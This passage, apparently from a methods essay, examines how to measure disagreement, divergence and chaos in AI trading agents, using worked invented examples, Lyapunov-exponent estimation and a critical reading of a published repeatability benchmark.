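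The time to first disagreement also needs a baseline. If the chance of disagreement is a constant d each day, the average wait is 1/d, which is 8.3 days at the invented baseline of 12% and five days at 20%. At the 12% baseline, 32% of pairs of unperturbed runs would disagree by day 3, so one early disagreement is weak evidence of sensitivity to the perturbation. About 8% of these pairs would not disagree within 20 days. The tester should record them as "more than 20 days", because dropping them would make the agent look less steady than it is.

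The first difference may be trivial, and τ doesn't show what happens afterwards. (Whether the gap then grows exponentially is a separate question, which requires a growth rate.) The position gap measures how different the holdings are at each step:

G_t = ½ Σ_i |w_i,t − v_i,t|

Here w_i,t and v_i,t are the fractions of the two accounts held in asset i, with cash as one of the assets. The factor of one half makes the gap equal 1 when one account is all cash and the other all stock. Runs A and B have a gap of 1 at the close of days 3, 4, 5 and 13 and 0 on the other days, so the average is 0.20. If run B had bought on day 7 instead of day 6, the actions would still differ on four days, but the average gap would rise to 0.25.

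The position gap ignores risk. It treats two funds that track the same index as completely different holdings, and it counts a gap in a calm asset as much as an equal gap in a volatile one. This matters for agents like those of Barton and colleagues, whose median leverage (the size of a position relative to the money backing it) was 5.0 in both calm and volatile markets. Volatility differed 5.7-fold between the calmest and most volatile groups of trades, so equal gaps could mean very different potential losses. A tester can weight each asset's gap by its recent volatility, but the two index funds would still count as different holdings.

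### From holdings to money

Different holdings lead to different account values only when prices move. The next table follows the invented accounts from the first action that differs. Each account starts with $10,000, and cash earns no interest.

| Day | Stock's return | Run A | Run B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (A buys at the close) | – | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 4 | +2% | $10,200 | $10,000 | $200 |
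| 5 | −1% | $10,098 | $10,000 | $98 |
| 6 (B buys at the close) | +3% | $10,401 | $10,000 | $401 |
| 7 | +1% | $10,505 | $10,100 | $405 |
| 8 (both sell at the close) | −2% | $10,295 | $9,898 | $397 |

For small daily returns, the relative gap is roughly the difference in holdings multiplied by the return, added up over the days:

ln(V_A / V_B) ≈ Σ_t (w_t−1 − v_t−1) r_t

V_A and V_B are the account values, w_t−1 and v_t−1 are the fractions of each account held in stock at the previous close, and r_t is the stock's return on day t. Only days 4, 5 and 6 contribute to the gap, which is about 2% − 1% + 3% = 4%. From the close of day 6, both accounts hold only stock, so A stays about 4% ahead while the gap in dollars changes with the stock's price.

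The same four flips can leave almost no gap in returns or a large one, depending on the market. Run A sells on day 13 and run B on day 14. If the stock rises 4% on day 14, the second disagreement cancels the first and both runs finish with almost the same return. If it falls 2% instead, A's lead grows to about 6%.

Testers usually report three outcomes. The total return is R = V_T / V_0 − 1, where V_0 and V_T are the first and last account values. The Sharpe ratio, scaled to a year of 252 trading days, is

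S = √252 × mean(r_t − r_f) / sd(r_t − r_f)

where r_t is now the account's daily return, r_f is the daily interest on a safe investment and sd is the standard deviation. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak:

M = max_t (1 − V_t / max_s≤t V_s)

After eight days, run A has gained 2.9% and run B has lost 1.0%, a difference caused by one purchase made three days late. With r_f set to zero, their Sharpe ratios are 3.7 and −2.4. But both have a maximum drawdown of 2.0%, because both held the stock when it fell on day 8.

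Each outcome measure can mislead. Two runs can earn equal returns from opposite trades, as when B catches up. A Sharpe ratio from a short test is very imprecise, with a standard error of about √(252/20) ≈ 3.5 for 20 daily returns. It is also undefined for an agent that always stays in cash. Maximum drawdown measures only the worst decline and tends to grow with the length of the test, so it is comparable only between runs of equal length.

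For K runs, the spread of any outcome x is the standard deviation

s = √[Σ_k (x_k − x̄)² / (K − 1)]

where x̄ is the average. The tester computes it separately for the clean and perturbed runs, and also compares the averages, since a perturbation could lower every return by the same amount without widening the spread. High agreement between actions doesn't guarantee a small spread, as Zhang and colleagues observed in their repeated trading runs.

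A standard deviation from a handful of runs is itself uncertain. *EvolveTrade* (2026), which tests trading agents that revise their own strategies, ran each agent three times. A fixed comparison agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 ± 0.14 in January 2025 and 5.88 ± 0.63 that September. If results are roughly normally distributed, a spread of 0.14 measured from three runs is compatible with a true spread from about 0.07 to 0.88. The plus-or-minus figures also cover only reruns of the same month. The uncertainty about how the agent would have done in another month is probably several times larger, since each month has only about 20 trading days.

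### Why days are the unit

Trades made on the same day share one market, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) examined 2,627 trades by four of their own company's agents. Each agent could hold up to five positions at once, and from May each ran as two parallel copies. When the second copy opened a position, the first already had one open in the same asset and direction 31% of the time. Naja and colleagues calculated uncertainty both by trade and by day, and they advise readers to rely on the daily estimate when the two disagree.

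Even a weak link between trades matters when there are many of them. If each day has m trades and any two on the same day have correlation ρ, treating them as independent understates the variance of the average by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Barton and colleagues' trade-level intervals are off by a factor of 2.5, which corresponds to a factor of 6.25 in the variance. One of their main samples has 6,400 positions over 47 days, or about 136 a day. If each day had the same number of positions, a correlation of only 0.04 between positions on the same day would produce that error.

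*Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a study of agents that bet on prediction markets, shows why the choice of what to resample can matter. It calculated intervals by resampling single trades, and only one of five betting policies had a return clearly above zero, with an interval from 3.8% to 30.0%. An interval about 30% wider around the same midpoint would include zero. The result could still hold, because bets on unrelated events may be nearly independent, but resampling single trades can't show whether it does.

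### Resampling whole days

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. To apply it to days, the tester takes these steps:

1. For each day, compute the disagreement among unchanged runs, the disagreement between clean and perturbed runs, and the difference between the two.
2. Draw as many days as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some days appear twice or more and others not at all. Every asset, trade and repeat from a chosen day comes with it.
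3. Average the differences over the drawn days and store the result.
4. Repeat this several thousand times (Naja and colleagues used 4,000 draws) and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Subtracting within each day helps because a confusing day raises disagreement in both arms.

The excess of 8 points in the invented example could come entirely from four of the 20 days, with the perturbation adding 40 points of disagreement on each of those days and none on the other 16. Resampling days then gives an interval from 2 to 16 points, because the sensitive days may fill only one of the 20 places in a draw, or eight of them. If the tester had made 100 comparisons per day in each arm and treated them all as independent, the interval would run from about 5.7 to 10.3 points. That interval describes these 20 days well but is far too narrow for the next 20.

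Twenty days is still a small sample for this method. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, tested the bootstrap by simulation and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 91% of the time with 12 independent groups and 92% with 15. Intervals based on the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one, contained it 93% to 95% of the time. For the invented agent, the t interval runs from 0.3 to 15.7 points, so the evidence for any effect is weak.

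More repeats of the same days would hardly help. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between test questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question. With days in place of questions, the squared standard error of an average over N days with K repeats each is

SE² = (V_day + V_repeat / K) / N

where V_day is the variance between days and V_repeat is the variance between repeats of one day. Raising K shrinks only the second term. Wang found that in paired comparisons of language models on standard tests, the variation between answers is usually the larger part, so repeats are worth paying for there. The agents that judged return series showed the opposite pattern. Repeated runs accounted for 26% to 46% of the variance of a single verdict with Opus, Sol and Terra, and differences between the series accounted for the rest. A tester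 can estimate both terms from a small pilot and then decide whether to buy more repeats or more days.

Neighbouring days can also depend on each other, particularly in a closed-loop run, so the tester can resample blocks of several days instead. *AIDA* (2026), which studies AI outages and automated trading on blockchains, resampled whole calendar weeks and checked the results with 14-day blocks. It notes that even those don't remove all dependence. A test of 20 trading days contains only four weeks, which is too few for resampling by week to work well.

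Resampling days doesn't work for maximum drawdown, because drawdown depends on the order of the days and shuffling them creates paths that never happened. The tester needs complete closed-loop runs from many starting dates, preferably far enough apart that the runs don't overlap. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) studied simulated groups by resampling whole runs first, then the agents within each chosen run. The tester can adapt this two-stage method to trading by drawing starting dates first, then clean and perturbed runs from each date, and recomputing the difference in drawdown each time.

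## The view that chaos means exponentially growing divergence

On the strict view, a trading agent is chaotic only if an arbitrarily small difference between two runs grows exponentially, on average, while the system stays within bounds. People often use the word more loosely for any agent whose repeated runs end far apart. Runs can separate without meeting the strict definition, for example because the agent draws new random numbers every day or because one early purchase left one account richer. The distinction matters when trying to make runs repeatable, because fixing the random seed is enough for an agent that is only noisy, but in a chaotic system any remaining difference, however small, will eventually become large.

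### Sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, study programs that bid for advertising space and use a standard definition of sensitive dependence. Let F be the rule that turns the system's present state into its next state, and let F^k be the same rule applied k times. The system depends sensitively on its starting point if there is a fixed distance ν > 0 such that, for every state x and every δ > 0, some state y less than δ away from x satisfies

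|F^k(x) − F^k(y)| ≥ ν for some number of steps k

Starting the two runs closer together does not prevent the separation. It usually only delays it.

Sensitive dependence alone does not make a system chaotic. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of the rule x → cx with c > 1, under which any two different starting values move apart forever. An account that earns 1% a day follows this rule. Two such accounts that start at $10,000 and $10,001 are about $12 apart after 250 days, but compound interest is not chaotic. The strict view therefore also requires the system to stay within bounds, so that trajectories keep folding back towards each other and separating again.

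The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate. If a small gap δ_0 becomes δ_n after n steps, then

λ ≈ (1/n) ln(δ_n / δ_0)

Suppose a gap of 0.001 becomes 0.032 in five steps. It has grown by a factor of 32, and ln 32 is about 3.47, so the exponent is 3.47 / 5 ≈ 0.69 per step. Since e^0.69 is about 2, the gap doubles at each step. A negative exponent means the gap shrinks.

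Real gaps grow less evenly. The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), has a long-run exponent of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Starting it at 0.300 and 0.301 gives these gaps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.577 |

The gap shrinks at step 3, and the first five steps give an exponent of 0.59 instead of 0.69. By step 8 the gap can no longer grow steadily, because the two values cannot be more than 1 apart. *"Chaos" in energy and commodity markets* (2016), which estimates exponents from commodity prices, also notes that the growth formula holds only while the gap is small.

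The formal definition in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) deals with both problems by taking limits:

λ_max = limsup_{t→∞} limsup_{δ_0→0} (1/t) ln(δ_t / δ_0)

The definition takes the starting gap to zero first, so that the gap never reaches the system's bounds, and then takes time to infinity, which averages out the uneven steps. The exponent is called "maximal" because a gap can grow at different rates in different directions, and the exponent is the largest of these rates. It can be positive without chaos if the system sits at an unstable equilibrium. For example, any nudge to a pencil balanced on its point grows at first, but the pencil ends up lying still.

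### Estimating the exponent from two runs

A tester who can copy the whole system can measure the exponent with two trajectories, a method that goes back to Benettin and colleagues:

1. Let the system run until it has settled, then copy its state and shift the copy by a tiny distance d_0.
2. Advance both versions by a short interval Δt and measure the new distance d.
3. Record ln(d / d_0).
4. Pull the copy back to distance d_0 from the original, in the same direction.
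5. Repeat N times and average.

λ ≈ (1 / (N Δt)) Σ_k ln(d_k / d_0)

Pulling the copy back keeps the gap small, so it never reaches the system's bounds. Keeping the gap's direction at each rescaling lets it turn towards the direction of fastest growth over time. Anagnostides and colleagues started with a distance of 10⁻⁸, rescaled every 0.5 time units over 2,000 units, and discarded the first 200 units.

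Numerical noise can produce a false exponent. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, offers a rough model of the error. If both computations carry noise of relative size σ, the method reports about

max{λ, ln(√2 σ / d_0)}

With noise of 10⁻⁷ and a starting distance of 10⁻⁸, the test would give an exponent of about 2.6 per step even for a perfectly stable system. With a starting distance of 10⁻⁵, the noise term falls to about −4.3 and no longer obscures the real value. The tester should therefore repeat the measurement at several starting distances, because a false exponent rises as the distance shrinks while a real one stays the same. Jones found false positives of this kind in early runs of a 70-billion-parameter model, where one late step of the calculation used lower precision.

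This method suits a numerical policy in a simulator, where the tester can set the account and every input exactly. It works much less well for a language model accessed through a company's interface, because the tester cannot change a prompt by 10⁻⁸, and random sampling in each run would hide such a small difference anyway.

### Estimating it from one recorded series

Sometimes the tester has only one record, such as a year of prices or account values, and can't start a second run. With Rosenstein's method, the tester finds two moments in the record when the system was in almost the same state and treats them as the starts of two nearby trajectories.

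One value rarely describes a state, so the tester combines several past values:

y_t = (x_t, x_{t−τ}, …, x_{t−(m−1)τ})

Here τ is the delay between values and m is the number of values used. For every y_t, the tester finds the nearest other state, excluding those close in time, and follows both forward. The tester then averages the logarithm of their distance over all pairs at each step and plots it against the number of steps. If the distances grow exponentially, the plot contains a straight rising section whose slope is the exponent.

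This method gives misleading results on noisy data because it selects the closest pairs, many of which are close only by chance. For example, in a series of 1,000 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, where each number is a state, a number's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.0005 away, but the numbers that follow the two are about 0.33 apart on average. The log distance jumps by roughly 6.5 in one step and then stays flat. A line fitted through the jump slopes upwards even though no small difference has grown.

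Prices are harder still to test because they move much like random walks. The distance between two random walks grows with the square root of time, so its logarithm rises by about 2.3 between step 1 and step 100, a slope of 0.023 per step. Between step 1 and step 1,000 the slope is only 0.0035. The estimated growth rate is therefore positive but shrinks as the window lengthens. A careful tester looks for a stretch where the logarithm rises in a straight line, then runs the same calculation on simulated noise with similar day-to-day correlation.

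A simulated stock market shows how hard such results are to interpret. In *Bimodal Dynamics of the Artificial Limit Order Book Stock Exchange*, Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher (2025) gave 10,000 simulated traders equal money and shares and ran the market 50 times, for 5,000 rounds each. In every round, each trader drew a random forecast within 15% of the current price and either bid for one share or offered one. All 50 runs began identically, with a price of 10. In 22 runs the price settled near 6, and in the other 28 it fell to zero and stayed there.

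Steinbacher and colleagues applied Rosenstein's method to each run and found small positive exponents on average. At a delay of 250 rounds the average was 0.00022 per round, so a gap would take about 3,150 rounds to double. They concede that such small values do not conclusively prove chaos, but say the values still suggest "intermittent chaotic behavior or low-dimensional chaos".

Their own figures give reasons to doubt even that. An exponent is a property of the system and shouldn't depend on the delay the analyst picks, but the average fell from 0.00098 at a delay of 50 to 0.000004 at a delay of 4,500. Among the 22 runs that kept a positive price, the largest exponents at delays of 50, 250 and 500 were 0.00149, 0.000298 and 0.000149. These are in exact inverse proportion to the delay, as if the calculation had divided the same number by each delay. The 28 runs that ended at a fixed price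 of zero also had positive exponents on average.

Chaos is also not needed to explain the split between the two endings, because the traders' random draws differed from run to run. A better test would give two runs the same draws and move a single share from one trader to another at the start of one run.

Prices can also swing wildly without a positive exponent. *Structure-generating mechanisms in agent-based models* describes a simulated market in which half the strategies follow trends and half follow an estimate of fundamental value. Prices showed many bubbles and crashes, but both the market's exponents were typically negative, with one close to zero. The paper's explanation is multistability, meaning the market has several stable states and can end up in any of them.

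### Controllers, auctions and language-model loops

The clearest measurements come from systems that a researcher can copy and restart. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured exponents for controllers of simulated physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. These tasks did not involve markets, but the controllers learned by reinforcement learning, as many trading agents do.

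The researchers trained controllers with three methods on seven tasks, using three seeds for each combination. They then shifted the starting state by 10⁻⁴, tracked the gap between the original and shifted runs for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten, and averaged the growth exponent over 20 starting states. With a controller that did nothing, the exponent was zero in every task, so the growth in the other runs came from the trained policies' actions.

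Two of the methods produced negative exponents in the three simplest tasks. The other method, Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the task and plans with it, had small positive exponents there, from 0.015 to 0.033 per step. In the four tasks with more complex bodies, every method produced positive exponents. Dreamer V3's exponent was highest, at 0.169, when the figure only had to stand, so the gap between two runs doubled about every four steps. Its controllers still scored 973 out of 1,000 on that task, so a chaotic controller can perform well on average. In a walking task, though, changing the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs separate after about 50 steps and led to clearly different total rewards.

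Young and Pugeault then added a training penalty for unstable predicted futures. In the standing task, the penalty reduced the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065, while the score fell only from 973 to 962. The exponent remained positive in six of the seven tasks.

Their test for chaos also requires the sum of a system's exponents, one for each dimension of its state, to be negative. When the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative, a small cloud of starting states stretches while its volume shrinks. If both are positive, they call the system unstable. The rule fails for the logistic map, which has only one exponent, so the sum is positive whenever the map is chaotic, even though its values stay between 0 and 1.

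The advertising programs that Anagnostides and colleagues studied are closer to trading. Each program multiplies its estimate of an advertising slot's value by a number m and bids the result. It raises m when it has received more value than it paid for, and lowers m when it has paid too much. Because the winner of a slot pays the second-highest bid, each program's adjustments can change what the others pay.

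Anagnostides and colleagues designed a market in which the competing programs imitate Chua's circuit, a chaotic electronic circuit. The largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.142 per unit of time, so a small gap between two runs doubled about every five units. They chose the items and minimum prices to produce this result. The example proves that simple bidding rules can be chaotic, but doesn't show how often real markets are chaotic.

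Chaos also appeared in a much simpler market with two programs and two items, where both programs start from the same multiplier and update it in discrete steps:

m → m × e^{η(v − m)}

Here v is the value each program places on its preferred item, with the other item worth 1, and η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly a program reacts to its latest result. With v = 2, the multiplier settles at 2 when η is 0.9, alternates between two values when η is 1.1, and never settles when η is 1.5. Multipliers below 1 can never help the bidder, and forbidding them removes the chaos in this market and leaves a two-step cycle.

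In this small market, average revenue approached 4 in both the chaotic and calm cases. But in another market, where a single program's bids followed the logistic map, average revenue and the value delivered to the bidder both fell far below their calm level of 2. A tester therefore can't determine from a positive exponent alone whether an agent will lose money.

Jones's October 2026 study concerns language models directly. Normally a model picks one word and reads it back before choosing the next. Jones instead fed back the average of all possible words, weighted by their probabilities. With the prompt held fixed, the model then maps one list of numbers to another, much like the logistic map but with 896 numbers in the smallest model. Depending on the temperature and on a constant shift applied to the model's internal values, the loop either repeated a fixed phrase or wandered without repeating.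 Jones called a setting chaotic if its exponent exceeded 0.001 and the loop had no cycle of up to 32 steps.

Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic settings of the smallest model twice each, changing only which other requests the hardware processed alongside them, which introduces tiny rounding differences. With 64-bit numbers, 190 of the chaotic pairs moved more than 1% apart, while 182 of the periodic pairs stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps. The most probable words eventually differed in 173 of the chaotic pairs and 7 of the periodic pairs. When he kept the sizes of the calculations fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit.

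The exponent λ also predicted when the runs would separate. A rounding difference d should reach 1% after about ln(0.01/d)/λ steps, which is about 107 steps for d = 10⁻¹⁶ and λ = 0.3. The measured times were close to the prediction, with a median ratio of 0.91. This strongly supports the strict view, because no one could have predicted the timing from a general claim that the system is unreliable.

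The result is hard to apply to trading agents for two reasons. First, with the coarser 16-bit numbers that many deployed models use, almost all pairs separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones. Second, an ordinary agent reads back actual words, in a text that keeps growing.

Jones also tested a larger model on complete answers to 256 school mathematics problems. Regrouping the requests changed 21% of the answers when the model fed back averaged words, although it solved few of the problems in this mode. Regrouping changed only 6% when both runs received the same recorded feedback, as in a frozen replay, and 2.3% when the model wrote word by word as usual at temperature 0.

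### Buy, hold and sell

There seems to be no published Lyapunov exponent for an actual trading agent, though this is based on a brief search of preprints only. The nearest figures describe whole markets rather than individual traders. For example, *Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part II* (2014) gives an exponent of about 0.74 per step, which measures how fast two price paths separate in a model market whose traders follow technical rules.

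The literature may have this gap simply because the exponent is poorly suited to agents with only a few possible actions. Suppose an agent sells everything when an indicator reaches 70. Indicators of 65.000 and 65.001 lead to the same action, so the difference between the actions is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Indicators of 69.9999 and 70.0000 lead to opposite positions, so a difference of 0.0001 becomes a difference of 1, which gives an "exponent" of 9.2 in one step. A starting difference of 10⁻⁸ would have given 18.4. The result depends on the starting difference the tester chooses, as Jones's false exponents did, so it isn't a property of the agent.

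Prices move in ticks and prompts consist of characters, so the arbitrarily small change that the definition requires often doesn't exist either. Jones notes that at temperature 0 his loop can take only finitely many values and must eventually repeat. The same holds for any deterministic agent that has finitely many possible states and receives no new data. Strictly speaking, such an agent can't be chaotic, though it might not repeat for as long as anyone trades with it.

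Finite-size measures avoid these limits by asking how fast a gap grows once it is large enough to matter. The tester picks a gap Δ and a factor q, measures the time T(Δ) that the gap takes to grow from Δ to qΔ, and averages over many pairs of runs:

λ(Δ) = ln q / ⟨T(Δ)⟩

For an agent that can hold any fraction of its account in stock, the gap between two runs' positions is a suitable measure because it can't exceed 1. Both runs must use the same prices and the same random draws. The tester also has to count pairs of runs whose gap shrinks, or the growth will look faster than it is. The following invented doubling times show how exponential growth differs from other kinds of growth.

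| Position gap | Exponential growth | Growth by a constant amount per day | Random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 3 days | 6 days | 12 days |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 3 days | 12 days | 48 days |

With exponential growth, λ(Δ) is 0.23 per day whatever the size of the gap. In the other two columns, it starts at 0.23 and falls as the gap widens, so a tester who looked only at the first doubling could not tell the three apart.

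For an agent that is always fully invested or fully in cash, the position gap is either 0 or 1 and has no intermediate sizes to time. The tester can instead vary the size of the perturbation, δ, and record the time τ until the first differing action. If a hidden difference grows exponentially until it reaches the size Δ* that changes a decision, then

τ ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ* / δ)

With an exponent of 0.2 per day, a perturbation ten times smaller delays the first differing action by ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5 days. If the difference instead persists without growing, like an extra cent in the account, it changes a decision only on a day when the agent is within about a cent of some threshold. The chance of that is roughly proportional to the size of the difference, so a perturbation ten times smaller makes the average wait ten times longer, for example 50 days instead of five. This test requires perturbations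 that span a wide range of sizes and are all small enough to be harmless, but they need not be infinitesimal.

### The same position but different wealth

Many claims that an agent is chaotic are based on a chart of account values that start out equal and then spread apart. An agent whose runs keep returning to the same position can also produce such a chart.

Consider two runs over the same historical prices, with no trading costs and no interest on cash. A purchase puts the whole account into one stock and a sale turns it all into cash. Let w_t be the fraction of run A's account held in stock after the decision on day t:

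- after a purchase, w_t = 1;
- after a sale, w_t = 0;
- after a hold, w_t = w_{t−1}.

The fraction v_t for run B follows the same rule. If both runs buy on day t, then w_t = v_t = 1 whatever they held before, and if both sell, both fractions are 0. A single shared purchase or sale therefore removes any gap in positions. The positions can also become equal again without a shared trade, as when B buys a stock that A already holds.

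Wealth has no such reset. If r_t is the stock's return on day t, run A's account follows

V_A,t = V_A,t−1 × (1 + w_{t−1} r_t)

and run B's does the same with v in place of w. Dividing one by the other gives

V_A,t / V_B,t = (V_A,t−1 / V_B,t−1) × (1 + w_{t−1} r_t) / (1 + v_{t−1} r_t)

When the positions are equal, the last fraction is 1, so the ratio of the accounts stays at the value it had when the positions became equal again. Only returns earned while the positions differ can change it.

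The two invented accounts in the previous section behave this way, with run A about 4% ahead from the day run B bought the stock. Suppose both runs made the same trades from then on and doubled their money every year. After five years, that day's gap of $401 would have grown to about $12,800. The curves would separate exponentially on a chart in dollars but run parallel on a logarithmic scale, because the gap would grow only through compounding, as with the two accounts earning 1% a day.

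An agent that draws new random numbers on each run will repeatedly disagree with its other runs, and each disagreement multiplies the ratio of their wealth by a new factor. If the disagreements are independent and typically move the ratio by 4% in either direction, the spread after 25 of them is about 4% × √25 = 20%. The logarithm of the ratio follows a random walk, so the spread grows with the square root of the number of disagreements, much more slowly than an exponential. Divergent return curves alone therefore don't show chaos, and a tester who suspects it should plot the positions as well.

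Partial purchases also weaken the reset, but the gap still tends to close. If each purchase spends 10% of the remaining cash, a shared purchase multiplies the gap in positions by 0.9. Ignoring price moves between purchases, the exponent is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 per shared purchase.

The reset can be undone in two ways. First, some agents read their own account value or notes. An agent told to sell after a 2% fall from its peak may hold the same stock in both runs but have different peaks, so the runs can separate again without any new perturbation. Second, trades can move prices, which the derivation assumes they do not. In the market of Saxena and colleagues, the price rises by $1 for every $1.05 added to the models' average forecast. If every model raised its forecast by $1.50 whenever the price rose by $1, a price gap between two runs would grow by a factor of 1.5/1.05 ≈ 1.43 per round, an exponent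 of about 0.36, for as long as the models kept reacting that strongly. Testing for chaos in such a market requires rerunning all the agents together with the same random draws, because replaying one agent against recorded prices removes the feedback that makes the gap grow.

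## The view that an agent which cannot repeat its actions has no strategy

An agent whose runs disagree every week but never separate exponentially isn't chaotic under the strict definition. Zhang and colleagues, who presented *AlphaForgeBench* at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, still consider such an agent too unreliable to trade. They argue that a model which acts differently on identical data "lacks a coherent trading policy" and only labels each day with the action that looks most reasonable.

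On this view, a strategy is a rule that links situations to actions, and a backtest estimates how well that rule would have done. If the agent trades differently when it is given the same prices again, the first run's return measures only one particular series of trades. A ranking based on one run per model then partly reflects luck. Zhang and colleagues add that picking the best label for today ignores trading costs and the effect of today's purchase on tomorrow's choices, both of which a policy must account for.

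One objection is that a policy can be a set of probabilities, as it often is in reinforcement learning. An agent that buys with probability 0.60 every time it faces a certain situation has a stable policy, even though two runs will disagree on 48% of such days.

Still, an agent too small to move prices can't raise its expected profit by choosing at random between a better and a worse action. Randomness would help only if other traders could otherwise predict the agent's actions and exploit them. When two actions are equally good, choosing at random does no harm. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases in Barton and colleagues' replay, but they found no measurable economic cost.

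### Five runs of the same year

Zhang and colleagues base their argument on a year of daily bitcoin trading, from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2026. Each day the model received the past 30 days of prices and trading volumes with common technical indicators, and replied with buy, hold or sell. A purchase used all the money in the account, a sale converted everything to cash, and trades had no fees. They ran each model five times at temperature 0 and five times at 0.7. The introduction to the experiment mentions seven models but names only six, which are the six in the results.

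| Model | Agreement at 0 | Agreement at 0.7 | Days with any disagreement (0 / 0.7) | Returns at 0 | Returns at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 87.6% | 39.9% / 40.3% | −20% to +5% | −15% to +10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 81.4% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.9% | 67.9% | 53.7% / 85.9% | −40% to +10% | −30% to −10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 70.9% | 65.8% / 69.0% | −30% to +10% | −30% to +10% |
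| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.7% | 73.0% | 88.4% / 77.6% | −40% to −10% | −40% to +20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48% | 32–41% | 95.7% / – | about −50% to near 0% | – |

The agreement figures are averages over pairs of runs, except for Gemini 3 Pro. Its two figures are for the pairs with the lowest and highest agreement. A dash means the text gives no figure.

High agreement between runs did not guarantee similar returns. Returns for GPT-5.2, the steadiest model, were still 25 percentage points apart at temperature 0. The clearest example is DeepSeek V3.2, whose runs agreed more often at temperature 0 than at 0.7 but had returns that were further apart, mainly because one run made money while the others lost it. With five runs per setting, a single unusual run can determine the range.

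Some of the published figures conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement at 0.7 appears as 70.9% in one passage and 79.0% in another, and DeepSeek's best return at 0 appears as both 10% and 40%.

The average agreement figures also conflict with the share of days on which runs disagreed. Five runs form ten pairs, and at least four of those pairs disagree on any day when the runs don't all agree. DeepSeek's runs disagreed on 53.7% of days at temperature 0, so at least 0.4 × 53.7% = 21.5% of paired decisions must have differed. Pairwise agreement therefore can't have exceeded 78.5%, but the stated average is 83.9%. The figures for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok at temperature 0 are impossible for the same reason.

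These averages most likely give the share of runs that chose the day's most common action, which is higher than pairwise agreement unless the runs are unanimous. That would also explain why Gemini 3 Pro has a "step-wise agreement" of 61.4% at temperature 0 even though no pair of its runs agreed on more than 48% of days. If so, the models were less repeatable than they appear in the table, which strengthens Zhang and colleagues' case.

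Correcting for chance strengthens it too. Gemini 3 Flash held on about 80% of days. Suppose it bought on 10% and sold on 10%. Two unrelated runs with that mix would agree on 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 66% of days, so kappa, the agreement corrected for chance, is

κ = (0.853 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.57

The assumed split has little effect on kappa, which would be 0.54 even if all the other actions were purchases. But if 85.3% is instead the share of runs that took the most common action, pairwise agreement is between 71% and 80%, and kappa is between about 0.14 and 0.42.

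Correcting for chance also changes how the models compare. Grok 4.1 Fast held on 55% to 60% of days and divided the rest about evenly between buying and selling. Assuming 60% holds and using the published agreement, its kappa is 0.57, the same as Gemini 3 Flash's, although its raw agreement is almost ten points lower. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same mix of actions, it would reach 44% agreement by chance, which is within its observed range of 36% to 48%. The claim that models show "no consistency" in their decisions could therefore be true of Gemini 3 Pro, but it is too strong for the others.

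### Missing memory and forced choices

Zhang and colleagues think the instability arises partly because the model has no record of what it bought or sold, so it evaluates each day separately. They also attribute it to the need to turn continuous indicators into one of three actions.

An agent that forgets yesterday's purchase may well reverse it today, but missing memory can't by itself explain why two runs answer the same question differently. The rule "own bitcoin when its price is above its 50-day average" has no memory of past trades, yet it always gives the same answer for the same prices.

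The description of the prompt mentions neither the current position nor earlier trades. If the description is complete, all five runs received identical text on any given date, whatever they had done before. Zhang and colleagues say that one early difference can cascade into different later decisions, and that small discrepancies accumulated this way for Gemini 3 Flash. But if the prompts were identical, an earlier trade could not have affected a later decision. The account values would still diverge, and the runs' actions could also agree less often as the year went on if the market became harder to interpret.

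The forced choice between three actions is a better explanation, but it only amplifies existing differences between runs, and these could not have come from the market data, which were the same in every run. At temperature 0.7, the differences come from random sampling. At temperature 0, Zhang and colleagues suggest that they come from rounding errors, or from noise in how some models route each word through different parts of the network.

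If so, some of the instability at temperature 0 comes from the way companies run their models. The traders in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* ran on local machines and almost always repeated themselves. They also received prompts that did not depend on their past record. The same study ran FinMem, an older trading agent that retrieves memories, three times over a year, and its average return stayed within one percentage point.

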